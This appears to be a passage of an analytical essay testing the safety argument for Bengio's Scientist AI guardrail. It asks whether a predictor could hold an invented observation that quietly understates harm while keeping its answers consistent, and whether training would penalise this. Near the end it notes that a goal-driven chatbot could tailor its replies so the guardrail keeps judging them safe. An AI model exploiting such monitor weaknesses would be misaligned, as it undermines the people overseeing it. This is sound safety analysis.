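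Bengio and colleagues also expect that a predictor steering towards harm would conflict with constraints on paraphrases, entailments and contradictions. But any coherent set of answers satisfies these constraints, even one based on invented evidence.

The underlying problem is how to train a capable AI to report honestly what it believes, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in a 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. As Bengio explains it, a model learns to answer questions about a variable from examples of that variable, and there are no examples for causes that nobody has observed. Checking the answers against each other doesn't require such examples, but it can't tell the honest set of answers from other coherent sets.

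Consistency could still help if honest answers were the easiest to keep consistent. A network that stores only P is simpler than one that stores P and an invented observation, so a preference for simple networks would favour honesty. The preference might be weak, though, since soft evidence adds only a number and a label to store. And a network that stores only Q may be no more complex than an honest one.

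Bengio said in his talk that his approach doesn't fully solve the problem. A predictor might fail to reveal something it knows, but he argued that with enough data and computation, people could trust it when it was confident. The 2026 argument's term for this property is epistemic caution. At a tolerance of 5%, a predictor fails if it gives a claim a probability below 2.5% when the claim's posterior probability is above 5%, or if it makes the corresponding error near 100%. A predictor that reports 2% for G instead of 30% fails this test.

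Under the argument's assumptions, such failures become a vanishing share of the questions people ask as training continues. But even 0.001% of a billion questions would be 10,000 dangerous turns. Bengio and colleagues accept that after any finite amount of training, a predictor may still be overconfident on some rare questions. All the errors caused by one invented observation could fall among those questions.

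### How much would the loss rise?

The objective in the 2026 argument still penalises distorted answers, even if they are consistent. But the penalty may be very small, and the loss that developers compute may not include it.

Suppose the honest chance of some harm is 1% and the predictor reports 0.01%. As in the earlier example of a rare defect, the expected excess log loss is 0.036 nats per question. If 1% of the training questions concern this harm and the other answers are honest, the average loss rises by only 0.00036 nats. The most coherent model that Potash tested had an average gap of 0.08 in log-odds between its direct and implied answers. If every question had an honest probability of 30%, an error of that size on each would raise the average loss by about 0.00067 nats, almost twice as much as the distortion.

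If training brought the excess loss close enough to zero, the predictor could not distort its answers this way. In this example, a predictor with an average excess loss below 0.00036 nats could not understate the harm this much on all of those questions. But at any higher loss, the size of the penalty alone can't rule out the distortion.

A small average penalty can still have a large effect on training. Suppose that, out of a billion training questions with known outcomes, ten million concerned the harm, and the harm occurred in about 100,000 of those. In each of these 100,000 cases, the distorted predictor's loss would be 4.6 nats higher than an honest one's. These cases would all push the predictor towards the honest answer, so training would probably correct the distortion.

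No outcomes exist for a harm that has never happened, so the distortion would have to show up in other parts of the loss. The table covers invented evidence about G.

| Part of the loss | Would it penalise the distortion? |
|---|---|
| Predicting recorded facts | Yes, if G affects facts in the data |
| Explaining recorded facts through unobserved claims | Yes, if G helps to explain them |
| Keeping answers consistent | No, if the predictor applies the evidence everywhere |
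| Deriving forecasts from beliefs about the past | Only if those beliefs are honest |

The last row refers to a design that Bengio and colleagues describe as one way to avoid rewarding consequences. One part of the objective fits the predictor's beliefs about the past to the data. Another part trains its forecasts to follow from those beliefs without changing them. If the predictor invented a future event, such as a rescue programme starting next year, its forecasts would no longer follow from beliefs fitted to the data, and the second part would penalise it.

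An invented event in the past could have the opposite effect. Suppose the data provide little evidence about G, and the invented trial has already lowered the probability of G to 2%. The second part of the objective would then help the false belief spread consistently to the forecasts, by training the predictor to forecast a 0.030% chance of harm instead of the honest 0.307%.

Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions a guaranteed share of the total weight, which would increase the penalty for distortion. If the share in the earlier example rose from 1% to 20%, the distortion would raise the average loss by 0.0072 nats instead of 0.00036. But the requirement helps only if the loss compares the answers with the right target. For an unprecedented harm, the target is the posterior itself, which is generally too hard to compute exactly. Training has to approximate it from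 evidence about related events, and the distortion might persist wherever that evidence is weak.

### Why a harmful invention may still be rare

A shared cause makes coordinated errors far more likely than 10^−20,000, but most of these errors would not serve any given harmful purpose. As a rough estimate, suppose each piece of soft evidence combines one of about a trillion claims with one of 256 strengths. Describing it takes about 48 bits, compared with 66,400 bits for the 10,000 separate errors. If every such description were equally likely, about one predictor in 280 trillion would have a given piece of evidence. If 1,000 different pieces would all allow the same harm, about one predictor in 280 billion would have one of them. Training would have to make these predictors billions of times more common before they became a realistic concern.

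This estimate is less reassuring about harms that require only general optimism. Some claims, such as that safeguards usually work or that people recover from mistakes, affect a very large number of answers. An imperfect network will probably misjudge some of these claims, and many of its mistakes could be too optimistic. A large enough error about one such claim might then make a predictor dangerous, even without a precise or unusual distortion.

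The reply most relevant to C_bad is that training doesn't favour harmful inventions. Bengio and colleagues call this requirement consequence invariance. To define it formally, they relabel possible futures that are equally likely under the starting distribution, such as the two results of a future coin toss, and leave the past unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if this relabelling doesn't change its answers. The posterior has this property because the data it conditions on belong to the past.

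By the same proof, a predictor that conditions on an invented past event is also consequence-invariant, because the event is added to the data and relabelling the future doesn't change it. So this property can't distinguish an honest predictor from one that has invented a clinical trial. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that it can, and they note that a predictor that gave the same answer to every question would have the property too. They rely on the invariance of the training process, which must not favour one predictor over another because of the effects of using it. A harmful invention could then become common only by accident, for example because it made the network simpler or because gaps in the records favoured it.

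LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, describes the result in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". Its plain-language account, *The Case for Scientist AI*, concludes that training "does not produce a schemer". The theorem supports a weaker claim. It sets an upper limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor, and that limit is low only if C_bad and R_shell are small enough.

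Bengio and colleagues did consider one kind of shared cause. A predictor might give too much weight to the idea that a hidden malicious agent explains the data, and they include the resulting errors in their analysis. They argue that if the posterior itself favoured such an explanation, people could find it by asking the predictor to explain the data. The predictor would also forecast more harm from the agent, which would make the guardrail stricter. Neither argument applies to an invented trial that found no harm, because the trial would look ordinary in an explanation and would make the guardrail more permissive.

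According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a persistent goal in a complex world requires many coordinated choices, "each adapted to circumstances". A fixed invented observation doesn't adapt, so it could not win a game of Go, where the right move depends on the opponent's last move. But a guardrail that doesn't adapt can still contribute to harm if the AI it monitors does. A chatbot with a harmful goal could tailor its responses to each user, as long as the guardrail kept judging them safe. Without such an agent, a predictor would have to steer events through its own answers, and one fixed observation would seldom be enough.
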